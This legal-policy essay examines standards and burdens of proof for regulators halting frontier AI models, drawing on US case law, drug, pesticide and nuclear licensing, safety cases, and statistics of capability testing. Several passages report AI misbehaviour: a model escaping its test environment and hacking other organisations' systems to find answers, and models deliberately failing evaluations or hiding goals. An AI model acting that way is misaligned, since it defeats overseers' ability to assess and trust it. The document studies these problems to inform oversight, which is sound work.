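In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute over overtime pay for people who sold food to grocery stores around Washington. The lower courts had required the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an exemption applied. All nine justices agreed that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, because it is the default in civil cases, and they listed three kinds of exception. A statute can set a higher standard. The Constitution can require one, such as before a state ends someone's parental rights. And courts have, in rare cases, required one when the government took "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as stripping them of citizenship.

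The law doesn't demand clear and convincing evidence for ordinary commercial sanctions. The Supreme Court has applied the preponderance standard to securities fraud, civil penalties and triple damages for patent infringement, and in *Steadman* it let an agency bar a man from his profession on the same standard. State courts are sometimes stricter. California's courts require clear and convincing evidence to revoke a doctor's licence, which takes years of training to earn, but only a preponderance to revoke an auto repair shop's registration. An AI company that has to withdraw a model is much more like the repair shop. It loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors, but nobody loses their freedom.

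The salespeople in *E.M.D. Sales* also argued that the employer should face a higher standard because it controlled most of the evidence, but the justices weren't persuaded. If an AI regulator asked for a lower standard because developers hold nearly all the facts, a court would probably refuse, and the regulator would have to ask the legislature instead.

### Confining people on a prediction

The closest legal parallel to blocking a model for what it might do is civil commitment, which confines people because of harm they might cause. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness when Texas police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a state hospital. He admitted that he was ill, so his six-day trial was about whether he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists said he probably was. The jury found that he was mentally ill and needed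 hospital care, and the court committed him. He appealed, arguing that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital against their will. This standard falls between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under a preponderance, the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. The Court thought this unfair to someone facing confinement, whose possible injury was "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state". It also worried that a jury might commit a person over a few isolated episodes of odd behaviour.

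The justices rejected the criminal standard partly because commitment isn't a punishment, doctors and relatives who keep watching a patient can correct a mistake, and leaving a seriously ill person untreated harms him too. The reason that matters most for AI is that psychiatrists can seldom be certain. A criminal jury decides "specific, knowable facts", whereas Addington's jury had to rely on experts to interpret undisputed facts. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and it wouldn't impose a standard that might "completely undercut" the purpose of commitment.

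*Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left experts and legislatures to deal with the unreliability of psychiatry. This objection is serious, because if psychiatrists often get dangerousness wrong, that seems a reason to trust them less. If regulators could offer less proof whenever a danger was hard to prove, they could act against any imaginable danger.

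The break-even formula from earlier, C/(eL), depends on the costs of error and the effectiveness of the measure, but not on how hard the danger is to prove. Difficulty of proof is therefore no reason by itself to lower the standard. But a regulator can't use a power that requires impossible proof, so a legislature that expects the power to be used sometimes should check that the regulator can meet the standard.

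In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to people awaiting trial. Prosecutors said that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family, and they had wiretaps and two witnesses who would link him to murder conspiracies. A 1984 law let judges jail such defendants before trial if the government proved by clear and convincing evidence that they were dangerous. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three, pointing to the standard of proof along with other safeguards, including cross-examination, written reasons and an immediate appeal. It also saw "nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, though such predictions have a poor record. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority's logic would let Congress impose a night-time curfew on the unemployed if it found that they committed a lot of violent crime.

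Prosecutors had to prove that no bail conditions could "reasonably assure" the public's safety, not that Salerno would commit another crime. In the rule P(R ≥ t | evidence) > s, the clear and convincing standard sets the required confidence, s, at about 75%, but the risk threshold, t, is much lower. A judge who was 75% sure that a defendant had at least a one-in-five chance of killing someone could presumably detain him.

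An AI law could similarly combine a high standard of proof with a low risk threshold. It could require clear and convincing evidence that a model poses at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that no filter or limit on access would bring the chance below 1%.

The law sets a lower standard of proof for confining someone who has already committed a criminal act. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the indefinite commitment of a man acquitted by reason of insanity of trying to steal a jacket. The Court required only a preponderance of the evidence, because proof beyond a reasonable doubt that he had committed a criminal act already indicated that he was dangerous.

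*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into other organisations' systems to find the answers to the test it was taking. Under the reasoning in *Jones*, a regulator that had firmly established such an incident could restrict that model on weaker proof of what it would do next. The argument is less convincing for the model's successor, which may behave differently.

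### What "likely" harm means

Courts also have to predict harm when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order issued before a full trial. The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's sonar training off southern California because sonar can injure whales. The Navy answered that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years, but its own assessment had predicted hundreds.

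The lower courts had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and held that plaintiffs must show such harm is *likely* without an injunction. They must also show that they will probably win the case, that the balance of hardships favours them and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The environmental groups lost because the Navy's need to train outweighed any harm to the whales.

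Someone who sues for damages has to prove that the harm happened, but someone seeking a preliminary injunction under *Winter* only has to show that it is likely to happen. Judges also accept rougher evidence at this stage because the trial is still to come. This only partly helps a regulator who is worried about an unobserved capability, because "likely" also sets a risk threshold. Even if a judge were certain that a model had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, the pandemic would not be likely enough to meet the standard.

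Such a rule can be very expensive. In the earlier example, a $2 billion measure would avert half of a $200 billion loss. If the danger has a 40% chance of being real, the measure saves an average of $38 billion after its cost. A judge who read "likely" as more likely than not would still refuse to order it. The government could argue that exposing millions of people to a 40% chance of disaster is itself an irreparable harm, but it would be unwise to count on a judge agreeing.

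A government agency seeking an injunction may have to meet the same test as a private plaintiff. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the *Winter* test to the National Labor Relations Board because Congress hadn't clearly told judges to use a different one. So an AI law that only lets an agency "seek an injunction" might require the agency to show that catastrophe is likely. If legislators want courts to act on a smaller risk, they should write that into the law, for example by letting a judge halt a model that poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe.

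### Is a model speech?

The first court to face this question did not decide it. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself after months of sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as *The Listener’s First Amendment* recounts. The case then settled without a definitive answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026).

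Courts will get more chances to rule on the liability of AI developers. By August 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 such cases, Tone reports. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

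Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, both because people have a right to receive information whatever its source and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't. Barthold agreed that agents complicate the question because they act as well as talk.

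Iorio's position seems right, and it means the government's reason for blocking a model matters a great deal. An order against a model that can hack on its own concerns what the software does, while an order against one that explains how to grow a pathogen concerns information.

Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people don't read a model's billions of weights that way. Even if weights are speech, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) suggests that the government could sometimes restrict them. In that case, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

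### Predictions in speech cases

When a law restricts speech, judges examine the government's reasons, much more strictly if the law depends on what the speech says. This review, like the substantial evidence test, has no fixed percentage, but it largely determines how much evidence a prediction needs.

In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise weaken or fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review, because the law didn't depend on what the stations broadcast. The leading opinion deferred to Congress's predictions but required evidence that the harm was real, and the Court sent the case back for more. In 1997, with tens of thousands of pages of new evidence, the Court upheld the law five to four, asking only whether Congress had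 drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

The Court gave California no such deference in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to children and defended the ban with studies that linked the games to aggression. Because the ban depended on what the games showed, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. The studies found correlations, mostly small ones, and one of the researchers had found similar effects from cartoons. California argued that under *Turner* it could act on a reasonable prediction. The Court answered that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

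The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful of these cases for unobserved capabilities. Congress had told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose it in the United States, partly because China might demand the data of its 170 million American users. TikTok said this was "unlikely". The Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the law affected speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data collection had nothing to do with what people say. Without needing the government's classified evidence, it found the prediction reasonable even if China had not yet used TikTok this way, because China had a long record of gathering data on Americans.

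Judges would probably review a law against models that can hack on their own as they reviewed the TikTok law, if they thought it affected speech. But the justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their TikTok decision, and they were deferring to Congress. When President Trump tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, federal courts blocked the ban because he had exceeded his powers under a 1977 law, which he later invoked unsuccessfully for his tariffs. Singling out a company is also risky. TikTok differed from other apps because a foreign adversary could control it, and an order against only one of several American companies with similar models would need a comparably good reason.

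A law based on what a model tells people would be closer to *Brown*, though national security would strengthen the government's case. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court said the government didn't have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". A ban on detailed weapons instructions would probably survive on similar reasoning, without clear and convincing proof that anyone would use them.

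Stopping publication in advance is usually the hardest restriction on speech to justify. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) objects to pre-approval of models partly for this reason, noting that the law normally punishes harmful speech afterwards. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, partly because wrongly allowing it could have contributed to a nuclear war. He was in effect weighing that harm against the harm of wrongly stopping the article. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

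Even laws that only gather evidence can raise free speech problems. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to Lawfare, the appeals court's ruling may affect other AI transparency laws. If xAI wins, regulators may find it harder to get the evidence that a high standard of proof would require.

### Should AI law adopt it anyway?

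A legislature can require clear and convincing evidence even when the Constitution doesn't. The best reason to do so is distrust of the officials who could halt a model, and the events of 2026 justify some distrust. As HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains, on June 2 the White House set up voluntary government reviews of new models, lasting up to 30 days, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The order against Anthropic followed ten days later.

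That same month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against releasing its next model without approval, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. OpenAI started with a limited preview at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The title of Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, is accurate, and that system has no published standard of proof.

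A preponderance standard would still leave officials a lot of room to choose their targets. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and each model is 55% likely to be dangerous, given the evidence. An official could halt the model of whichever company had annoyed the president and leave the other four alone. If the law required clear and convincing evidence, the official couldn't halt any of them.

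A mistaken suspension would also be expensive. The Center for Data Innovation points out that companies often develop models in months, so a short delay can matter. It compares pre-approval to the safety review of a new aircraft, which takes five to nine years. That comparison overstates the delay from a 45-day suspension, but a company could still lose many of its customers in that time.

However, a higher standard is a poor defence against political targeting. If the evidence against all five models rose to 80%, the official could again pick the disfavoured company. Anthropic's June framework suggests a more direct remedy, holding all models of equivalent capability to the same standards and letting a developer challenge unequal treatment quickly in court. A very demanding statute might also encourage officials to bypass it through informal means such as Lutnick's phone call, which didn't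 require clear and convincing evidence.

The best argument against the higher standard comes from *Addington*. The Court protected Addington because he stood to lose much more than the state did. Restricting a catastrophic model might lose the developer a few weeks of sales, while releasing it might kill people who never agreed to the risk. The break-even formula would rarely support a 75% standard when the losses are that unequal.

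Regulators may also not get enough proof until the harm has happened. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, or odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model has the capability than if it doesn't. Reaching 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 19, and reaching 75% takes 57. A worried expert or a rising trend line will rarely be such strong evidence, because experts worry about some dangers that turn out not to be real, and trends sometimes stop.

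A test in which the model succeeds could easily provide clear and convincing evidence of a capability. Evaluators can run such a test safely for hacking, as OpenAI did before it concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, so the standard can at least be met for that capability. But nobody can safely test whether a model could seize control of a country, so waiting for clear and convincing evidence that it could might mean waiting until it had done so.

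## Who should carry the burden, and can a developer prove a danger absent?

American law normally requires whoever asks for an order to prove that it is justified. Congress can reverse this rule, as it has for medicines and pesticides. There is a good case for doing something similar with the most capable AI models, because their developers hold most of the evidence and can produce more of it cheaply. But no developer can prove beyond doubt that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Tests can show that a model rarely succeeds at the tasks someone tried, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks no one tried. The best compromise is to require the regulator to give a solid reason for concern and then require the developer to answer it.

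### Whoever asks loses a tie

Andrew Ondecko mined coal for 31 years and then claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The Labor Department's judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong. Under the department's "true doubt" rule, a tie went to the worker, so Ondecko won.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the true doubt rule by six votes to three. The Labor Department argued that the "burden of proof" the Administrative Procedure Act places on whoever proposes an order is only the burden of production. The majority concluded from how lawyers used the phrase in 1946, when Congress passed the Act, that it meant the burden of persuasion. A worker who seeks benefits therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

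The ruling limits what an AI regulator could do without Congress. The justices objected that the department's reading would let each agency decide which side has to persuade. If the Commerce Department required developers to prove their models safe at its formal hearings, it would probably lose for the same reason unless Congress had passed a statute putting that burden on developers.

Congress could do that simply by requiring a licence. The company would then be the one asking for an order, whereas the government has to ask for one if companies may sell a model until they are stopped. The dissent in *Greenwich Collieries* quoted a 1945 complaint from New York lawyers that either side could count as the "proponent" in a licensing case, depending on who won. The majority thought the Act was compatible with requiring the applicant to persuade the agency. But once the applicant presents credible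 evidence, the agency has to rebut it and can't simply "stand mute".

Courts seldom move the whole burden without instructions from a legislature. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son, and the hearing judge thought the evidence was close. The parents argued that the district should bear the burden because it knew more. The justices disagreed, calling decisions that put the entire burden on the other side from the outset "extremely rare". They noted that Congress had addressed the parents' disadvantage by making schools share information. An AI law could likewise give the regulator access to models and test results without moving the burden.

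### Reasons to move the burden

The law allocates burdens based on policy, who possesses the evidence, and which side is probably right, according to the legal textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018). In *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), Hay models considerations like these economically, and begins by asking why plaintiffs should ever have the burden. If both sides knew whether a claim was good, and every dispute went to trial, nobody would bring a bad claim. Courts could then save money by presuming that the plaintiff was right.

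Hay argues that the usual rule makes sense because real plaintiffs are often unsure of their case or hope to extract a settlement. A regulator worried about an unobserved capability is about as unsure as a plaintiff can be. If it never had to present any evidence, it could force developers to answer one weak case after another.

Hay nevertheless gives four grounds for putting the burden on the defendant: the plaintiff is probably right, presenting the evidence would cost the plaintiff more, the plaintiff has more at stake, or a mistake in the defendant's favour would do more harm. The first favours most AI developers, since most models couldn't cause a catastrophe, but it favours them less when a model already completes several steps of a dangerous task. The other three usually favour the regulator. A developer has the weights, the training records and versions of the model that don't refuse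 dangerous requests, and the public has far more to lose from a pandemic than the developer has from a delay.

Responsibility for the risk is another reason to put the burden on the developer, which chooses to create the model and keeps the profit. The developer can also usually reduce the danger more cheaply than anyone else, by adding a filter or checking who its customers are. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should put costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and his argument applies at least as well here.

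Developers might reply that they don't know what an untested model can do either. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Admiralty* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court refused to shift the burden to a defendant, Plano, because it had no information about the disputed facts. The court said that earlier cases had shifted the burden only when the other side had special knowledge of the facts. But an AI developer can usually find out what its model can do by running a test, so its ignorance is a good excuse only when no test exists.

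### How much the burden changes

Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer makes almost no difference if the standard stays at a preponderance of the evidence, because it only changes who wins a tie. It makes a large difference if the developer must also meet a high standard. For example, if the developer must be 75% sure that a model's risk doesn't exceed a legal threshold, the regulator can act whenever the chance that it does is 25% or more.

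| Who must persuade | How sure they must be | Chance of excessive risk at which the regulator can act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 75% | Above 75% |
| Regulator | 50% | Above 50% |
| Developer | 50% | 50% or more |
| Developer | 75% | 25% or more |
| Developer | 95% | 5% or more |

Asking a developer for strong proof of safety is therefore the same as asking a regulator for weak proof of danger. In the earlier example of the $2 billion measure, the regulator should act on any chance of danger above 2%. A law could get the same result by requiring the developer to show with 98% confidence that there was no danger. The second version sounds much harsher, but the only difference is who has to gather the evidence.

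### Products that need permission

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept sending the application back because its safety data were inadequate. Her first specific worry was nerve damage. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Kelsey didn't need to prove that danger, or even think of it at first, because the company had to show the drug was safe and couldn't.

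Since 1962 drug companies have also had to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Here the phrase means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect, and the FDA has traditionally expected at least two such studies. This is far more demanding than the reasonableness check that courts apply to agencies. It is also a standard for proving that an effect exists. Companies have to test for safety as well, but rare side effects are often discovered only after approval, because even a large trial includes just a few thousand patients.

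Nuclear regulators require "reasonable assurance" that a reactor won't endanger the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has declined to equate this with 95% confidence or any other percentage. Its predecessor once let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before anyone had shown that it could run safely, provided the company proved this before operating it. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once the company had spent millions, it would be very hard to refuse permission to operate the reactor. The company got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. Regulators would face the pressure Douglas described under an AI law that required little evidence of safety before training but strong evidence before release.

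Before 2016, a company that notified the EPA of a new chemical could start production after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Since then, the law has required the EPA to make a finding first. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If it has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical while someone gathers the missing information. The law doesn't formally give the company the burden of persuasion, but missing evidence now delays the company. A slow agency can also hold up harmless products, and the EPA has often missed its deadline.

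The closest precedent for regulating an unobserved capability is the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Energy Department had to show that radiation doses would stay within set limits for a million years, which nobody could observe. Regulators acknowledged that absolute proof was impossible and instead required a "reasonable expectation" that the limits would be met. Analysts had to use the full range of defensible assumptions, not only the most extreme ones, and could not leave out an important factor just because it was hard to measure. That last requirement is much better than the court's instruction in the Maine lobster case, which was to omit effects the agency couldn't predict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff concluded that the design met the long-term safety requirements, but by then Congress had stopped funding the project.

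### Affirmative safety and safety cases

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues propose a similar burden for AI. A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that their risk stays below each limit before building or releasing a high-risk system. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper doesn't specify whether these limits apply per model, per company or per year. A regulator would have to settle that first, because fifty models that each just met a limit of 1 in 1,000 could together carry a risk of about 5%.

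The paper accepts several kinds of evidence, including how a model behaves, what happens inside it, how its developer trained it and how well the developer guards its weights. One of its best ideas is to test the developer's tools for detecting deception. Someone would prepare perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and give the developer only cases in which all of them behaved identically. If the tools couldn't pick out the deceptive models, a clean result on the real model would be weak evidence that it wasn't deceptive.

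The usual way to organise such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four possible arguments in 2024. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted to behave, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. In 2025 researchers sketched a full safety case based on outside controls, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a research programme on safety cases.

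Anthropic's current policy includes something similar, Risk Reports, which give the company's view of the danger from its models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company, the authority to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than a company reviewing its own reports, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

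A safety case can easily become a way to justify a decision someone has already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator should therefore have its own staff try to refute each argument, and should see the failed tests as well as the ones a company selects.

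### Is this a ban by another name?

Many people object that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. They are right about the strictest versions. A developer that had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that its model could never help a terrorist wouldn't release another capable model. The illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 also comes close to a ban if the developer can use only test results to show that its model meets it.

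*Shifting the burden of proof*, a blog post that argues for putting the burden on developers, gives a reason to try anyway. It objects to the idea that a company may release a model as long as outside evaluators can't find anything wrong with it. Evaluators have less money, expertise and access than the companies, and their methods may never catch every danger, so under that rule a poorly funded evaluator makes every model look safe.

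A legislature can avoid a ban by choosing what the developer has to prove. It could ask for proof that the model *together with its safeguards* keeps the risk below the threshold, so a model with a dangerous ability could still be sold if it had good filters. It could also apply the duty only to the few most capable models, and let a developer release a model to approved customers while it gathers evidence for a wider release. With a standard of proof of, say, 75% and a risk threshold of 1%, such a law would be strict but companies could comply with it, though they would still need a way to show that a model can't do something.

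### How many failures show that a model can't do it?

Suppose evaluators set a model a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. Let p be its true chance of succeeding on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

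p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000, evaluators need 2,995 trials without a success, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% |

A computer can run 3,000 attempts at a hacking task, but nobody will organise 3,000 exercises in which teams of biologists plan a weapon. If ten such teams all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Even a low rate can matter a great deal, because criminals who tried 10,000 times with a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

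The 95% in this calculation means that a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would have succeeded at least once in 95% of such tests. It is not a standard of proof, because how sure a regulator should be after a clean result also depends on how worried it was beforehand. Suppose the regulator began with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4, that the model could succeed that often. A clean result is about 20 times less likely if the suspicion is true than if the model never succeeds, so the odds fall to 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2%. That would satisfy almost any standard of proof, provided the test was a good one.

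*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. It also describes a procedure that checks results as they arrive and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

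That saving is relative to fixed-size tests that allow a few lucky successes. It can't reduce the 2,995 straight failures required, because any method that declared the ability absent after fewer would be wrong more than 5% of the time for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Testing for several dangers raises the number. With ten capabilities and a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly clearing any of them, the simplest correction allows 0.5% for each, which requires about 5,300 straight failures per capability.

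### When the test is the problem

The 3/n rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do. Running one prompt 3,000 times measures only how the model handles that prompt. If evaluators run 30 different tasks 100 times each, they have 3,000 results but only 30 tasks, and failure on all 30 is still consistent with a success rate of almost 10% on tasks of that kind. Even this bound requires the 30 tasks to be a fair sample, and nobody can draw a fair sample of the ways to invent a new weapon. Outsiders may also find better prompts or build better tools after the release, which can raise the success rate on every task at once.

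Weak elicitation does even more damage. Let q be the chance that the whole test is blind, meaning that the model would fail every attempt even if it had the ability, perhaps because the evaluators gave it poor tools. A capable model then produces a clean result with probability

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same. If q is 20%, the regulator who started with a 20% suspicion still has a 5.7% suspicion after 2,995 failed attempts, compared with 1.2% if the test were perfect. After a million failed attempts, it is still 4.8%. Past a certain point, then, a developer that wants to reassure a regulator should stop adding attempts and improve the test to lower q.

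A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose, and the test would then miss the capability. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of watching a model's outputs can rule this out, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and found that many call for evidence of properties that outside evaluators can't check with the access they have, such as the absence of hidden goals.

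They also want evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors reading a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers, with false alarms on only 1% of honest ones. They propose a trial scheme in which an independent body sets the minimum accuracy in advance, and a verifier repeats the developer's analysis on secure hardware and publishes the outcome even if the analysis fails. They admit that a detector could work well in the trial without identifying what causes the model's behaviour.

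Seth and Sankarapu are right about hidden goals but a little too pessimistic about capabilities. A goal may appear only in circumstances that nobody can stage, but evaluators can try to draw out a hidden ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the ability without the password. A developer that has trained its model hard on a dangerous task in a secure setting, and still seen it fail, therefore has much better evidence that the ability is absent than one that only prompted the model. This method works less well for novel weapons, because nobody has good examples to train on.

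### "We can't rule it out"

AI companies faced this problem before regulators did, and some put the burden of proof on themselves. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with only basic protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Otherwise it had to add stronger protections, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

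That month, Anthropic first used its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They included filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and over 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had with every earlier model. It said it might remove them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

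OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, meaning that it could significantly help a novice cause severe harm. At the launch, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" of this and called its choice precautionary. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing the system without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". A month later, OpenAI gave the same explanation for treating one of its GPT-5 models as having "High" capability.

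NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this approach as a model for other developers. If weak tests mean more safeguards, a developer that finds the safeguards expensive also has a good reason to test better.

The rule is easy to accept partly because its consequences are mild. Both companies still released their products, with filters that sometimes refuse a harmless question. If they had been barred from releasing a product whenever they couldn't rule out a danger, they would have been under enormous pressure to find a way to rule it out. The rule is also voluntary, and Anthropic has since loosened it. Version 3 of its policy, released in early 2026, moved the capability thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would prompt other developers and governments to act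 together. Instead, according to AI News, its models entered what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", where test results were worrying but didn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Both have a point. Anthropic still errs on the side of caution in practice, as it did with Mythos 5 and novel weapons, and OpenAI did the same when it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. But a company can rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, so they can't substitute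 for a law.

### Making the developer answer

American pesticide law shows how a legislature could split the burden. *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), a D.C. Circuit case about DDT, held that any "substantial question of safety" required the government to begin cancelling a pesticide's registration. The manufacturer then had to prove the product safe. The EPA's hearing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Hearings*, still work this way. The party seeking cancellation must present an affirmative case, but anyone defending the registration bears the "ultimate burden of persuasion".

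The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977) shows what the first step requires. The EPA had suspended most uses of two pesticides, heptachlor and chlordane, because they caused tumours in mice and rats. Over 90% of Americans had traces of them in their body fat, but nobody had shown that the pesticides caused cancer in people. The hearing judge recommended against suspension because he would not call the animal evidence conclusive. The agency overruled him, and the court agreed that conclusive evidence wasn't necessary. The EPA needed only the support of "respectable scientific authority", even if other scientists disagreed. The manufacturer, Velsicol, then failed to show that its products were not carcinogenic in animals.

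Velsicol also argued that the danger wasn't an "imminent hazard", which the law required for a suspension. The court answered that the term wasn't limited to a crisis and also covered a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that a full cancellation would take. The pesticide statute defines the term roughly this way, and Congress could put a similar definition into the FRONTIER Act to cover risks from next year's models.

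The court gave Velsicol the burden partly because it read "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act as the burden of production, a reading the Supreme Court later rejected in *Greenwich Collieries*. But the court gave a second reason in a supplemental opinion (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977), which was that Congress had itself moved the burden to manufacturers in 1964. The Administrative Procedure Act allows exceptions made by statute, so manufacturers still carry the burden. An AI law should state plainly who carries the burden and not leave that to an agency's regulations.

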